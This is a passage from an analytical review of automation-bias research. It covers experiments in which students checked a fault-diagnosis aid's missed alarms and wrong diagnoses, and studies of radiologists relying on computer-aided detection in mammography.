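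The number of clicks was probably not the main problem. At 14.43 clicks a minute, the students who had only heard the warning opened a reading about every four seconds, yet most of them overlooked the fault. They may have been opening readings of subsystems that were working properly, or they may have seen the value drift and waited for AFIRA to confirm that it mattered. Someone who knows from experience that the alarm can stay silent has reason to act on the drift at once, without opening more readings.

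At fault 13, the second without an alarm, 22.2% of the students who had only heard the warning overlooked the fault, down from 80% at the first. The rate among students who had experienced failures in training remained 18.2%. This suggests that one failure during the test helped about as much as the two in training. The sampling analysis stops at fault 9, however, so it can't show whether the students who had only heard the warning began to open more readings or different ones, or merely became quicker to believe what they saw.

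For commission errors, the students who had checked diagnoses more thoroughly were the ones who rejected the wrong one. For omission errors, the training changed both sampling and detection, but differences in sampling between students did not reliably predict who detected the fault. This contrast may be partly due to the measures used. The verification score counts readings relevant to a particular diagnosis, whereas clicks per minute include every reading.

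### Failures that teach one lesson at a time

A 2006 conference paper by Manzey, Bahner and Hüper, apparently an early report of the experiment with wrong diagnoses, adds the other half of a pattern. As Bahner and colleagues summarise it, participants who had met wrong diagnoses checked diagnoses more thoroughly but did not sample more between faults. Together, the experiments look like this:

| Failure met in training | Sampling between faults | Checking of diagnoses |
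|---|---|---|
| Missed alarms | more | no detectable change |
| Wrong diagnoses | no detectable change | more |

People seem to have learned which AFIRA function was unreliable and adjusted only the checks related to it. Bahner and colleagues compare this with the distinction between compliance and reliance in research on simple warning systems. Compliance means acting when a warning sounds, and reliance means taking no precautions while the system indicates that all is well. False alarms and missed alarms appear to affect the two differently, though researchers still disagreed about whether compliance and reliance were fully independent.

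This pattern is hard to explain if complacency is a general attitude towards a machine. A student who had lost faith in AFIRA as a whole should have checked more closely both when it raised no alarm and when it gave a diagnosis. However, Muir and Moray found in 1996 that distrust spread from one function of a system to another, so whether it spreads may depend on the task, or on how clearly people can tell the functions apart.

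The safer reading is that the two kinds of checking can change separately. Bahner and colleagues go further and conclude that omission and commission errors are independent, noting that students who made one error were no more likely to make the other. Their sample is too small to support that conclusion, because a moderate connection could easily be missed among 23 people when only six avoided the commission error. The finding that wrong diagnoses left sampling between faults unchanged also came from an exploratory analysis.

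By the time fault 14 occurred, every student had worked through at least two faults that AFIRA had failed to report, and some had worked through four. They had ample reason to doubt the aid, but none of them had seen it give a wrong diagnosis, and nearly three quarters accepted its diagnosis of fault 14.

Differences in training can't explain the whole gap between the 74% error rate here and the 21% in the experiment with wrong diagnoses. Even if 12 participants in that earlier experiment had only heard the warning, and they made all five errors, their error rate would have been 42%. The rest of the gap must have another cause, such as a harder fault, a difference between the participants, or chance in two small samples.

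Bahner and colleagues recommend that training include failures of every function operators will rely on. This is sensible because a warning alone left most students unprepared for the first missed alarm. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* says that training cannot prevent automation bias, which is true if "prevent" means eliminate. But in *Misuse of automation* (2010), Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey reported commission errors among 4.5% of participants who had already encountered one wrong diagnosis, compared with 20.4% of those who had not.

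A trainer who follows this advice has to choose how many failures to stage. Two missed alarms in ten faults may lead trainees to greatly overestimate how often the real aid fails, and checks based on that estimate take time from other work. If the trainer stages only one, trainees learn that the aid can fail but not how often. Neither of the 2008 experiments varied the number of failures. In the missed-alarm experiment, the test followed the training within the same session, so the results can't show whether the extra checking would last through months in which the aid was always right.

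## Complete checks of a fault diagnosis that still ended in error

In the missed-alarm experiment of 2008, about a fifth of the students who followed AFIRA's wrong diagnosis had opened every reading needed to refute it, so reduced sampling can't explain their errors. Manzey and colleagues found more such errors in two later experiments with AutoCAMS 2.0, and investigated what had gone wrong between opening the readings and sending the repair order.

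### Three aids and a manual group

The first experiment had 56 engineering students, randomly assigned to four groups of 14. Three groups used different versions of AFIRA. The diagnosis-only version named the fault and left the rest to the student. The action-list version also listed the steps for managing the fault, and the automatic-repair version carried out those steps as soon as the student confirmed the diagnosis. The fourth group worked manually throughout.

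After a training day, the students worked through five 40-minute blocks of six faults each. Everyone worked manually in the first and last blocks. In the three middle blocks, the aids diagnosed 18 faults correctly and then misdiagnosed a 19th. The manual group had to diagnose the same fault without advice, which gives a baseline that the 2008 experiments lacked. If the manual students had also got it wrong, the fault might just have been hard.

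While the aids were working properly, students opened an average of 93.5% of the necessary parameters, and this figure stayed stable over the three blocks. They opened fewer of the other relevant readings as the blocks went on, which Manzey and colleagues reasonably interpret as learning to check efficiently. An experimenter who counted every relevant reading would have recorded a decline and might have called it growing complacency.

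Students checked less completely when checking took more work:

| What a complete check required | Share of the check completed |
|---|---|
| Two readings | 97.6% |
| Three or four readings | 93.1% |
| Two readings and two interventions in the system | 91.1% |

The decline fits the rule that people check less when checking takes more effort. For the faults that required interventions, the automatic-repair group completed fewer steps than the other two aided groups. Most students in this group opened the readings but skipped the interventions. Students in this group were also the only ones who never had to operate the controls while the aid was working, and Manzey and colleagues suggest that they carried the habit of not using the controls into their checks.

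The automatic-repair group also averaged 20.9 seconds from the alarm to the correct repair order, compared with about 28 seconds in the other two aided groups. All three groups received the same diagnoses, so the automatic-repair group was faster because it accepted them sooner.

### Eighteen errors with one fault

The misdiagnosed fault divided the aided students from the manual ones:

| Group | Wrong repair order |
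|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 6 of 14 (42.9%) |
| Action list | 7 of 14 (50%) |
| Automatic repair | 5 of 14 (35.7%) |
| Manual | 1 of 14 (7.1%) |

The three aided groups did not differ significantly in the number of errors they made. The automatic-repair group accepted diagnoses fastest and skipped the most steps on complex faults, yet it made the fewest errors. A gap of one or two errors between groups of 14 students could easily be chance, but it provides no evidence that checking less led to more errors.

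The gap between aided and manual students is harder to attribute to chance. If the aids had made no difference, the manual group would have done this well only about 1.3% of the time. By then the manual students had diagnosed 18 more faults on their own, which may have helped them. But the aided students were about as accurate in the last block, without the aid, as they had been in the first, so they had not lost the skill. Most of them probably could have diagnosed the fault correctly if AFIRA had displayed nothing.

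Of the 18 aided students who followed the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every necessary parameter. Students who followed the diagnosis and those who rejected it did not differ significantly in how completely they checked.

A complete check therefore gave limited protection. At least 11 of the 35 students who checked the diagnosis completely (31%) still sent the wrong repair order, because only 24 students in total rejected the diagnosis.

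By a rough estimate, incomplete checking could explain at most about half of the errors attributable to the aids. If the aided students had erred at the manual group's rate, they would have made 3 errors instead of 18, so the aids account for about 15. Incomplete checks can explain at most 7 of those. The estimate is rough because the manual group made only one error. That group's true error rate could be as high as about a third, in which case the aids would account for only about four errors, and incomplete checks could explain them all.

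The aids nevertheless reduced wrong repairs overall. In the middle blocks, the manual group diagnosed 91% of faults correctly, compared with nearly 100% in the aided groups. Over all 19 faults, the average manual student sent about 1.7 wrong repair orders and the average aided student about 0.4. If students kept following 43% of wrong diagnoses, the aid would have to be wrong about one time in five before manual work was equally accurate. But people become more careful after a failure or two, so the aid could probably be wrong more often than that before it lost its advantage.

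### Seconds per reading

Students who rejected the wrong diagnosis and those who followed it did not differ in how many readings they opened, so Manzey and colleagues compared how long they spent on each one. In the preceding blocks, when AFIRA was right, the two groups had spent equally long per reading. When the diagnosis was wrong, the students who rejected it slowed down and spent significantly longer per reading than those who followed it, who kept to their usual pace.

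Manzey and colleagues conclude that the students who missed the error had looked at the readings without taking them in. They compare this with inattentional blindness, in which people miss something in plain view because their attention is elsewhere, and with the airline pilots who looked at a mode display without registering what it meant. On this account, the students kept clicking through the readings as they had learned to do but no longer compared the values with the diagnosis.

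A student who opens a flow meter and finds a low value where the diagnosis implies a normal one will naturally stop to think, and may look at the value again. The time per reading then rises because the student has already noticed the conflict, so the increase is not evidence that slower reading prevents errors. Manzey and colleagues describe the slowing in much the same way, as extra time that students spent after noticing the mismatch.

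The order of events could help settle this. If students who caught the error were already slower on the readings they opened before the first contradictory one, their slowness might have helped them catch it. If they slowed down only afterwards, they were reacting to the contradiction. Manzey and colleagues report averages that combine both periods.

The students who erred had worked at the same pace as the others in earlier blocks, which suggests that they hadn't always rushed. They may still have been less attentive. When a diagnosis is correct, a careful reader has no reason to pause, so a student who compares every value and one who clicks out of habit may both take four seconds.

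Two other possible explanations for the 11 errors are that the students did not understand the readings, or that they interpreted them to fit the diagnosis. Manzey and colleagues consider both unlikely, because the students were well trained and the readings unequivocally contradicted AFIRA. The manual group's results are further evidence against the first explanation, since 13 of 14 students with the same training worked out the fault. The case against the second is weaker, because people can misread even a clear number when they expect a different one, and the manual students had no diagnosis to influence what they expected.

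### Questions straight after the decision

In the second experiment, Manzey and colleagues stopped the simulation as soon as a student accepted or rejected the critical wrong diagnosis. They then asked the student what AFIRA had diagnosed, which readings the student had opened and how the values related to each other. By comparing the answers with the log file, they could sort the errors into three kinds:

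- **Incomplete checking:** the student had not opened everything necessary.
- **Looking without seeing:** the student had opened everything necessary but could not report correctly what it showed.
- **Discounting:** the student had opened everything necessary, could report the contradiction, and followed the diagnosis anyway.

All 88 engineering students in this experiment used the automatic-repair aid. Half of them received a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. AFIRA then gave each student either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses before the critical wrong one, which made four groups of 22. The experimenters told everyone to expect five blocks, so nobody could guess when the session would end.

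Reichenbach and colleagues had described the same 88 students in their 2010 conference paper. The error rates in that paper, 4.5% with an earlier wrong diagnosis and 20.4% without one, therefore come from this experiment and don't independently confirm its results.

Those rates correspond to 2 of 44 students and 9 of 44. Manzey and colleagues report the difference as significant, with a p-value below 0.03. An exact test, which suits such small counts better, gives about 0.05. If one more student in the early-failure group had erred, the result would not have been significant by the usual standard.

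An early failure also went with more thorough checking. Manzey and colleagues analysed this in the two groups with long sessions, where students who had met an early failure opened 97.4% of the necessary parameters and the others opened 92.0%. It is tempting to join the two findings and conclude that the failure made students check more and that the extra checks prevented errors. The results of the separate groups make this doubtful:

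| | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier failure | 6 of 22 erred | 3 of 22 erred (sampling 92.0%) |
| Earlier failure | 0 of 22 erred | 2 of 22 erred (sampling 97.4%) |

The groups differed in sampling in the long sessions but made almost the same number of errors there, three and two. Nearly all of the difference in errors came from the short sessions, which the sampling analysis left out. Students in the short sessions may well have differed in sampling too, but the published figures don't link more sampling to fewer errors in the same students.

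A longer run of correct advice did not lead to more errors either. Among students who had not experienced an earlier failure, six erred after 5 correct diagnoses and three erred after 20. This does not fit well with the idea that each correct diagnosis makes people gradually more careless until they stop checking. Students in the long sessions also had more practice with the system, but the counts are too small to conclude that long experience protects people.

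Students' stated trust in AFIRA was a poor guide to how much they checked it. After the early failure, they rated it as much less trustworthy, and their ratings took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover, but their checking stayed nearly complete throughout. In the group without an early failure, trust rose over the first three blocks, but sampling did not fall significantly.

### What eleven students remembered

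Of the 11 students who followed the critical wrong diagnosis, six had checked it incompletely and five had opened all the information needed to check it. Four of these five could not correctly report what they had seen. The fifth described the contradiction accurately but could not give a clear reason for accepting the diagnosis.

Three of the four who failed the recall questions had opened the nitrogen flow reading, which was much lower than normal, but said that it had been at the standard level. They would have seen the standard level if AFIRA had been right. The fourth could not recall how two readings related to each other, although the log file showed that he had opened both.

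The shared mistake suggests how the diagnosis could have misled them. These three gave the value that fitted AFIRA's diagnosis, whereas a student who had taken in nothing might have said that he didn't know the value. They may have glanced at the display without reading it and inferred the value from the diagnosis, misread the number because they expected a normal one, or read it correctly and misremembered it after the decision. Only the first explanation closely matches inattentional blindness. The second is a form of the confirmation bias that Manzey and colleagues had considered unlikely after the first experiment.

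Someone can also fail the recall questions without having been inattentive. Among the 77 students who correctly rejected the diagnosis, four could not recall all the necessary parameters they had checked. Unless they guessed, these four had used the evidence a moment earlier and then failed to report it.

Ordinary forgetting can't explain the whole pattern. Of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis, only 5% failed the questions about the readings. If everyone who had attended to the readings failed at that rate, four failures among the other five students would be extremely unlikely. But the 77 may have recalled the readings well because they noticed the conflict with the diagnosis, which was surprising, and people remember surprising things better. The other students' poor recall confirms that they hadn't noticed the conflict, but doesn't independently explain why.

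Manzey and colleagues conclude that 10 of the 11 students had withdrawn attention, either by checking incompletely or by looking at information without taking it in, and that the results support the attentional account in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. The narrower claim that people err because they sample less accounts for only six of the 11. The attentional account is hard to refute if any error after a complete check counts as evidence of inattention. The recall questions are valuable because they provide at least some evidence about attention besides the error itself.

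### When nearly everyone checks nearly everything

These experiments could not show much about whether incomplete sampling explains the errors, because almost everyone sampled nearly all of the necessary evidence. This is a ceiling effect, in which scores cluster near the maximum and real differences between people become hard to detect. If every student had checked every diagnosis completely, all the errors would have followed complete checks, regardless of how checking less affects errors.

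In the 2008 missed-alarm experiment, students opened only 60% of the relevant readings, which left much more room for their checking to vary, and the careful checkers did much better. The experiments may therefore disagree partly because students' checking varied more in some than in others. Partial checking could be dangerous in all of them but account for few errors where it was rare.

High averages can also hide important differences. Suppose each of 20 faults requires three readings. A student who samples 97.4% of the 60 readings skips one or two, and a student who samples 92.0% skips about five. The second student skips about three times as many, although both scores look excellent. If the five skipped readings belong to five different faults, a quarter of that student's checks are incomplete.

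The training and the warning about AFIRA also gave these students strong reasons to check. Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that effects which take months or years to develop at work had only a few hours in the laboratory. Operators in a real control room might sample much less information, and incomplete checks might then cause a larger share of their errors.

### Tired students who checked more

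In a sleep-loss experiment from the same laboratory, sampling differed much more clearly between participants who erred and those who did not. Thirty-two engineering students worked with AutoCAMS in two sessions a week apart, one during the day and the other between 4 and 8 in the morning, after more than 20 hours awake. Half used the diagnosis-only aid and half the automatic-repair aid. The only wrong diagnosis came after 36 correct ones, late in the second session, which was the daytime session for 16 students and the night session for the other 16.

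Students checked more at night than by day, although the researchers had thought that tired students might save effort by checking less. They opened 97% of the necessary parameters at night and 92% by day, and spent 22.7 seconds on a check rather than 19.6. Only 1 of the 16 students given the wrong diagnosis at night followed it, compared with 7 of 16 by day. The students seem to have known that they were impaired and compensated for it. They reported more effort at night and were slower to click the connection symbol in one of the secondary tasks, so they probably shifted some attention from that task to the diagnoses.

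Among the daytime students, the nine who rejected the wrong diagnosis had all checked it completely. The seven who followed it had opened 61.5% of the necessary parameters on average. These seven had already checked less than the other nine while AFIRA was right (75.5% against 94.9%), and their checking declined over the session.

The average of 61.5% doesn't show how many of the seven checked completely. Two could have opened everything if the other five averaged about 46%. The contrast with the three-aid experiment is still large, since completeness there did not differ significantly between those who erred and those who did not. The two experiments used much the same simulation, scoring and kind of student. One possible reason for the difference is that the students in the sleep-loss experiment had seen twice as many correct diagnoses before the failure, which gave partial checking more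 time to become a habit. But students in the 88-person experiment made no more errors after 20 correct diagnoses than after 5. Chance could also account for much of the difference, since there were only 18 errors in one experiment and 7 in the other.

The researchers chose which students faced the failure at night, so differences in skill or motivation are unlikely to explain the gap between day and night. Sleep loss led students to sample more information and make fewer errors, as the three-link chain predicts. But it also led them to spend longer and try harder, so they may have avoided errors mainly by paying closer attention to the readings, rather than by checking a few more.

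Clegg, Wickens and colleagues, in *Circadian Effects on Simple Components of Complex Task Performance*, tested whether time of day alone would have the same effect. Forty-nine people used AutoCAMS at either 5 a.m. or 5 p.m., and none were made to stay awake through the night. The morning group opened more readings between faults. When the aid gave its first wrong diagnosis, the morning group took more diagnostic steps than it had with correct advice, but the afternoon group did not.

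The extra steps did not help, as accuracy on the misdiagnosed fault averaged 0.17 and did not differ reliably between morning and afternoon. Clegg and colleagues define accuracy as correct repairs divided by all repairs attempted, so 0.17 is not the share of people who got the fault right on the first try. The evidence that the two groups checked differently is also weak, because the interaction between time of day and type of failure did not reach significance.

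Their participants had spent only 30 to 40 minutes learning AutoCAMS, while Manzey and colleagues trained their students for hours. They may have opened the right readings without knowing what they meant, which could explain why more checking was associated with fewer errors in the sleep-loss experiment but not in this one.

### Wrong advice and no advice

*Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, 2015) compared two ways an aid can fail in a process control simulation. Participants first worked for several trials with an aid that was always correct. At the first failure, one group received wrong advice and another received none. A control group worked without an aid throughout. If the only problem with a reliable aid were that operators lose touch with the system, the two aided groups would do equally badly at that failure.

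Correct advice lowered workload and made diagnosis faster and more accurate. When the aid failed, wrong advice reduced accuracy much more than missing advice did. People who suddenly had no advice took longer and were somewhat less accurate. Wickens and colleagues attribute the loss from missing advice to complacency and the larger loss from wrong advice to automation bias.

People without advice could still diagnose the fault fairly well, so a general loss of skill or awareness is unlikely to explain most commission errors. The wrong content of the advice did additional harm. Operators can see when advice is missing and then have to look for evidence, but they can accept wrong advice without looking. Wrong advice may therefore reduce accuracy partly because operators open fewer readings.

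Clegg and colleagues recorded diagnostic steps in a similar comparison. After the aid's wrong diagnosis, their participants faced another fault with an alarm but no advice. They took many more steps before attempting a repair, and their accuracy rose from 0.17 to 0.66. This fits the idea that missing advice prompts people to search. But the fault without advice always came second, so extra practice or having just seen the aid fail could also explain the additional checking and better accuracy.

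### Gaze in a chemical plant simulator

More recent work has added eye tracking to fault-diagnosis experiments. Ung (2025), in *Effects of Automated Diagnostic Tools on Human Performance during Failure Management*, studied alarm floods, in which one fault in a chemical plant sets off more alarms than an operator can work through. Twenty participants, mostly new to real plants, each handled two faults in a simulator, one with a diagnostic tool and one without. The eye tracker often failed, so only 25 of the 40 recordings were usable, and these came from 16 people.

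With the tool on, participants spent a smaller share of their viewing time on the alarm list and a larger share on the plant's key performance indicators, such as its production figures. This is reduced sampling if the alarm list is the evidence that operators ought to check, but Ung considers it an improvement because the list mixes the cause of a fault with its many consequences. Participants also answered questions about the state of the plant better overall with the tool, and in the harder scenario they were better at predicting what would happen next.

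That second finding rests on a single question about the future, and one result seems to contradict the general conclusion. For the harder fault, after the participant had taken corrective action, the awareness score in the thesis was 73% with the tool and 88% without it, yet the discussion describes this as a benefit of the tool. The gaze figures are shares of each person's total, so a larger share for one area means a smaller share elsewhere, even if the person still looks at the alarm list often enough to understand it.

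In a separate study, Ung tested 20 participants with a tool that could give either a correct or an incorrect diagnosis. When it was incorrect, participants responded more slowly, understood the plant less well and reported less trust in the tool, yet 85% followed its recommendation. The slower responses suggest that many participants noticed something odd, which would be closer to discounting than to looking without seeing. But people may also respond slowly because they are confused or searching in the wrong place. The measures listed for this study cover response times, accuracy, awareness, trust, intentions to rely on the tool and workload, but not gaze, so nobody can tell which of the 85% had looked at the evidence against the diagnosis.

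## Unmarked cancers in mammography with early computer-aided detection

In mammography, the cancers that CAD leaves unmarked are the counterpart of the missed alarms in the capsule experiments. Much of the evidence on them comes from ImageChecker, a program that the US Food and Drug Administration approved in 1998, long before deep-learning software was used in mammography. *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) cites a sensitivity of around 90% for the program and an average of 2.06 prompts per case. At that rate, it would produce about 2,060 prompts for 1,000 women, only about five of whom would have cancer.

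### Search first, then look at the prompts

The designers meant readers to search the whole image as usual before looking at the prompts. In that order, the prompts could add to the first search without weakening it. The procedure also required readers who had decided to recall a woman to keep that decision after seeing the prompts.

Suppose that a reader working alone recalls a cancer with probability u, and that a correct prompt rescues a proportion a of the cancers they would otherwise have missed. If the reader follows both rules, the chances of recall with CAD are:

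marked cancer: u + (1 − u) × a

unmarked cancer: u

With u = 0.8 and a = 0.5, the reader recalls 90% of marked cancers and still recalls 80% of unmarked ones. On these assumptions, CAD can't lower sensitivity. *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions* (Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues, 2013) quotes a similar assurance from the official labelling: "the potential for missed lesions is not increased" when readers use the program as labelled.

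The formula only holds if the first search is as thorough as it would be without CAD. A reader who expects prompts may search less carefully while still keeping to the prescribed order. Some experimenters record one decision before the prompts appear and another afterwards, but this design can't detect a weaker first search, because the reader already expects help when making the first decision. For example, radiologists reading digital mammograms from a large American trial rarely changed their decisions after CAD was added. Their average accuracy was 0.71 without CAD and 0.72 with it, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. These scores don't show how thoroughly the radiologists searched before the prompts appeared.

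Interactive CAD shows its finding for a region only when the reader asks about it, which makes it harder to consult the software before examining the image. In one test, readers' mean sensitivity rose from 25.1% without interactive CAD to 34.8% with it, measured at false-positive rates below 10%. Average reading time per case did not differ significantly, at 84.7 seconds without interactive CAD and 85.9 seconds with it.

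### Readers given a set full of missed cancers

Alberdi and colleagues began with data from a British trial of ImageChecker. In the trial, 30 radiologists, 15 radiographers and 5 breast clinicians each read 180 cases, 60 of them with cancer, once with CAD and once without, at least a week apart. On average, CAD made no significant difference to the readers' sensitivity or specificity. But the software had missed only about 16 of the cancers, too few to show reliably how readers handled its failures.

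The researchers therefore assembled a new set of 60 cases in which CAD had missed 20 of the 30 cancers. It had placed no prompts on 9 of those 20 cases and had marked only the wrong places on the other 11. Twenty readers from the trial viewed the set with CAD. Nobody told them that the software would miss far more cancers than before, and the researchers kept the set similar to the earlier ones so that readers would not notice.

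These readers recalled only 52% of the cancers, compared with an average of 76% with CAD in the trial. The experiment had no comparison group, so it could not show whether CAD had misled the readers or the cancers were hard to detect. The researchers then recruited 19 other readers to view the same cases without CAD, and this group recalled 68% of the cancers.

The last column of the table shows the odds of recall with CAD divided by the odds without it. The odds are the share of decisions to recall divided by the share of decisions not to recall.

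| Cases | Recalled with CAD | Recalled without CAD | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cancers, correctly marked | 81% | 90% | 0.47 |
| 11 cancers, marked only in the wrong place | 53% | 66% | 0.58 |
| 9 cancers, unmarked | 21% | 46% | 0.31 |
| 12 healthy cases with prompts | 8% | 13% | 0.58 |
| 18 healthy cases without prompts | 6% | 12% | 0.47 |

The gap was widest for unmarked cancers, at 25 percentage points. But the readers with CAD also recalled fewer cases in every other category. Even for cancers that CAD had marked correctly, where a prompt should only have helped, their odds of recall were roughly half those of the other group. Part of the gap for unmarked cancers therefore probably reflects a general reluctance to recall, whether CAD caused it or these readers were stricter to begin with.

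The researchers would have preferred to assign readers at random, but they planned the second group only after seeing the first group's results. They considered the groups equivalent in experience and qualifications, but 12 of the 20 readers with CAD were radiologists, compared with 6 of the 19 without it.

Six senior readers from the group without CAD later re-examined the cancers, knowing where each one was. Alberdi and colleagues concluded from the readers' ratings that six were probably undetectable by mammography. Once they excluded these six, recall of unmarked cancers was 33% with CAD and 54% without. The difference was still highly significant, but it is based on only five cancers. The ratio of odds also rises to 0.42, much closer to the ratios for the other categories.

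If every reader gave a decision on every case, the published percentages imply that readers without CAD recalled the four excluded unmarked cancers about 36% of the time, against about 6% for readers with CAD. A failure to search the right spot does not easily explain this gap, because looking harder should not reveal a cancer that can't be seen. Readers without CAD may have recalled these women because of something else in the image, or because they were more cautious about dense breasts and poor-quality films. Some of the cancers may also have been visible.

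At least some readers did not realise how badly the software was performing. Only 10 of the 20 returned the final questionnaire. Four of them thought CAD had missed the same proportion of cancers as in the trial, and five found the prompts more useful than before because fewer were distracting. These readers got no sign that they had made a mistake, unlike the students who sent a wrong repair order.

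A separate American experiment used 341 mammograms selected from more than 56,000. According to Patient Care Online, when CAD failed to mark a visible lesion, radiologists were less likely to recommend further evaluation than when they read without CAD. Because the lesions were visible, this result can't be explained by undetectable cancers. Taplin, one of the researchers, suggested that the radiologists might have believed CAD's interpretation rather than their own. For that to be true, they must have noticed the lesion and formed an opinion about it, which can't be determined from their recommendations alone.

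### False prompts and missed abnormalities elsewhere

Prompts can also affect the search of unmarked areas when readers don't trust the software. Zheng and colleagues compared mammogram reading under different cueing conditions in 2001, and Povyakalo and colleagues regard the results as strong evidence that incorrect output biased readers. *Detecting abnormalities in noncued areas of digitized mammograms* (Poller, Zheng and colleagues, 2002) examined the areas without prompts in a related experiment. It used 120 mammograms with 57 masses and 38 clusters of microcalcifications, tiny calcium deposits that can be a sign of cancer. The images appeared without prompts or in one of four prompted conditions, in which the software marked 90% or 50% of the abnormalities and placed 0.5 or 2 false prompts per image.

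One reader ignored the marked regions and reported abnormalities only in the unmarked areas. This reader found 76% of the abnormalities without prompts, but with prompts found only 43% to 60% of those in unmarked areas. The 76% is for all 95 abnormalities, though, while the lower figures are only for the unmarked ones, of which there were about 10 when the software marked 90%. If the software left the subtler ones unmarked, the reader would have found a smaller share of them even without prompts.

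The effect of false prompts is harder to explain in this way. Increasing them from 0.5 to 2 per image reduced detection in unmarked areas, even though the abnormalities there were presumably much the same. Overtrust in the software is an unlikely cause, since this reader was deliberately disregarding the marked regions. The extra marks may have distracted the reader or left less time for the rest of the image. Results from one reader cannot show how common the effect is.

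### Harm to the best readers on the hardest cancers

An average effect of zero can also hide opposite effects on different readers. Povyakalo and colleagues returned to the British trial, in which all 50 readers had seen the same cases with and without CAD. They measured the difficulty of a cancer by the share of readers who missed it without CAD, and a reader's skill by

discriminating ability = sensitivity + specificity − 1

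A reader who recalls people at random scores 0, and one who makes no errors scores 1. The 50 readers scored between 0.37 and 0.76. The researchers used regression to estimate the probability that a reader of a given skill would recall a cancer of a given difficulty, with and without CAD, and treated the difference as CAD's impact.

For the 44 less skilled readers, CAD raised sensitivity on the 45 easier cancers by 1.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 2.8). For the six most skilled readers, it lowered sensitivity on the 15 harder cancers by 14.5 points (3.4 to 25.7). These six recalled 40.4% of the harder cancers without CAD but only about 26% with it, which was below the 29.3% that the less skilled readers recalled without CAD.

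The small improvement covered many more decisions than the large loss, with about 32 more correct recalls in 1,980 decisions against 13 fewer in 90. CAD could therefore help more often than it harmed in this group of readers, while still making the best readers worse at the cases where a screening service needs them most.

The analysis was exploratory, and the researchers chose the dividing lines for skill and difficulty after looking at the estimated effects. Some of the six readers chosen as the best probably scored well partly through luck on the unaided reading, and would have done worse on a second reading even without CAD. Povyakalo and colleagues doubt that this mattered much, because discriminating ability was not significantly correlated with unaided sensitivity. But this is weak evidence, since the p-value was 0.08 and the six did have higher sensitivity on hard cancers. A better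 test would rank readers on one set of cases and measure CAD's effect on another.

The harm also did not clearly come from missing prompts. Separate comparisons for correctly and incorrectly prompted cancers found no significant effect in either group. In the regression, the largest estimated loss was for correctly prompted cancers, but only at the very top of the skill range, where there was a single reader. A reader using CAD can miss a correctly marked cancer by dismissing the prompt, especially when several obviously false prompts surround it, but relying on CAD would not be the cause of that error.

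### A missing prompt taken as evidence

It can be reasonable for a reader to give weight to a missing prompt. The earlier trial's three sets each had about 20 cancers and 40 healthy cases. In each set, one or two of the cancers had no prompts, compared with 6 to 11 of the healthy cases. At the midpoints of these ranges, 7.5% of cancers and about 21% of healthy cases were unmarked, so the absence of prompts reduced the odds of cancer to roughly 0.35 of what they had been.

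Suppose a reader sees a vague shadow and estimates a 10% chance of cancer. In the trial, the absence of prompts should lower that estimate to about 3.7%, so a reader who recalls women above a 5% risk would sensibly not recall her. In the new set, 30% of cancers and 60% of healthy cases were unmarked, so a missing prompt should only have halved the odds. The risk would then be 5.3%, and the same reader should have recalled her. A reader who relied on experience from the trial would have missed cancers in the new set without searching any less.

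This calculation assumes that the software's errors are unrelated to whatever made the reader unsure. In the trial they were related. CAD correctly prompted 37 of the 45 easier cancers but only 4 of the 15 harder ones. If a cancer is hard for readers to recognise, the software will probably miss it too, so a missing prompt is weak evidence that the shadow is harmless. Readers are most likely to want a second opinion on these cases.

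There is some evidence that readers took reassurance from CAD. Alberdi and colleagues compared each reader's decisions on the same cases with and without CAD in the trial, and found that about 28% had changed. When readers had been unsure about a healthy case without CAD, their decisions moved towards "no recall" with it. Decisions on cancers showed no such systematic shift. The researchers suspected that readers were treating missing prompts as reassurance, but they couldn't rule out chance variation between readings. A reader who is unsure about a healthy woman will often reach a more confident and correct decision on a second viewing, even without CAD.

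### How to separate the explanations

In their 2009 account, Alberdi and colleagues trace reduced search and stricter judgement to many causes, several of which don't require trust in the software. A reader may, for instance, feel less responsible simply because another check exists, much as people sometimes make less effort in a group. Recall decisions alone can't separate these explanations, but more detailed observations could:

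| Explanation | Observation that would support it |
|---|---|
| The reader stops searching early because there are no prompts | The eye never reaches the cancer, and searches of unprompted images are shorter than searches of the same images without CAD |
| False prompts take up the reader's time or attention | The eye never reaches the cancer, mainly on images with many false prompts |
| The reader drops a suspicion after seeing no prompt | The reader records a suspicion before seeing the prompts and withdraws it afterwards |
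| The reader requires stronger signs of cancer from the start | The eye rests on the cancer, but the reader rates it as less suspicious than in a session without CAD |

The prompts in the British experiments were on paper printouts, separate from the films. Nothing physically prevented readers from looking at the printout first, and the published results include neither reading times nor eye movements. Later laboratory experiments tracked people's eyes as they searched images with cues.

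The readers marked suspicious features on paper and graded their risk. If a reader marked the cancer but did not recall the woman, reduced search can't explain the error, because the reader had seen the cancer. If the reader did not mark it, they may have missed it or seen it and dismissed it. According to an AuntMinnieEurope report on a conference talk by Alberdi, a standard analysis found no net effect of CAD on the detection of lesions. Detection could still have fallen for the lesions that CAD left unmarked.

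In cases with prompts only in the wrong place, an empty printout can't have reassured readers. The gap between the groups was 13 points in these cases, compared with 25 in cases with no prompts. This is what one would expect if the absence of prompts persuaded some readers that a case was normal. But the two sets of cancers also differed in difficulty, and an empty printout could equally have led readers to stop searching or to judge a feature less severely.

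Alberdi and colleagues discuss requiring readers to record a provisional decision before they see the prompts. The record would show when a reader later withdrew a suspicion, and the requirement might encourage a full first search. It would not help if a reader had already become less cautious because CAD was available. The extra step would also take time, which could shorten the search.

### CAD in American screening

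Seven of 43 American mammography facilities adopted ImageChecker between 1998 and 2002. The data from all 43 covered 429,345 mammograms from 222,135 women. At the seven facilities, specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2% after adoption, and biopsies rose by about 20%. Sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but the increase was not statistically significant. The seven facilities detected almost the same number of cancers per 1,000 mammograms, 4.15 before adoption and 4.20 after.

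Radiologists at these facilities became more willing to recall women, and the recall rate rose from 10.1% to 13.2%. In the British laboratory comparison, readers with CAD had recalled fewer women. CAD therefore doesn't always make readers apply a stricter threshold for recall. In routine practice, the many false prompts may instead have led radiologists to recall women they otherwise wouldn't have.

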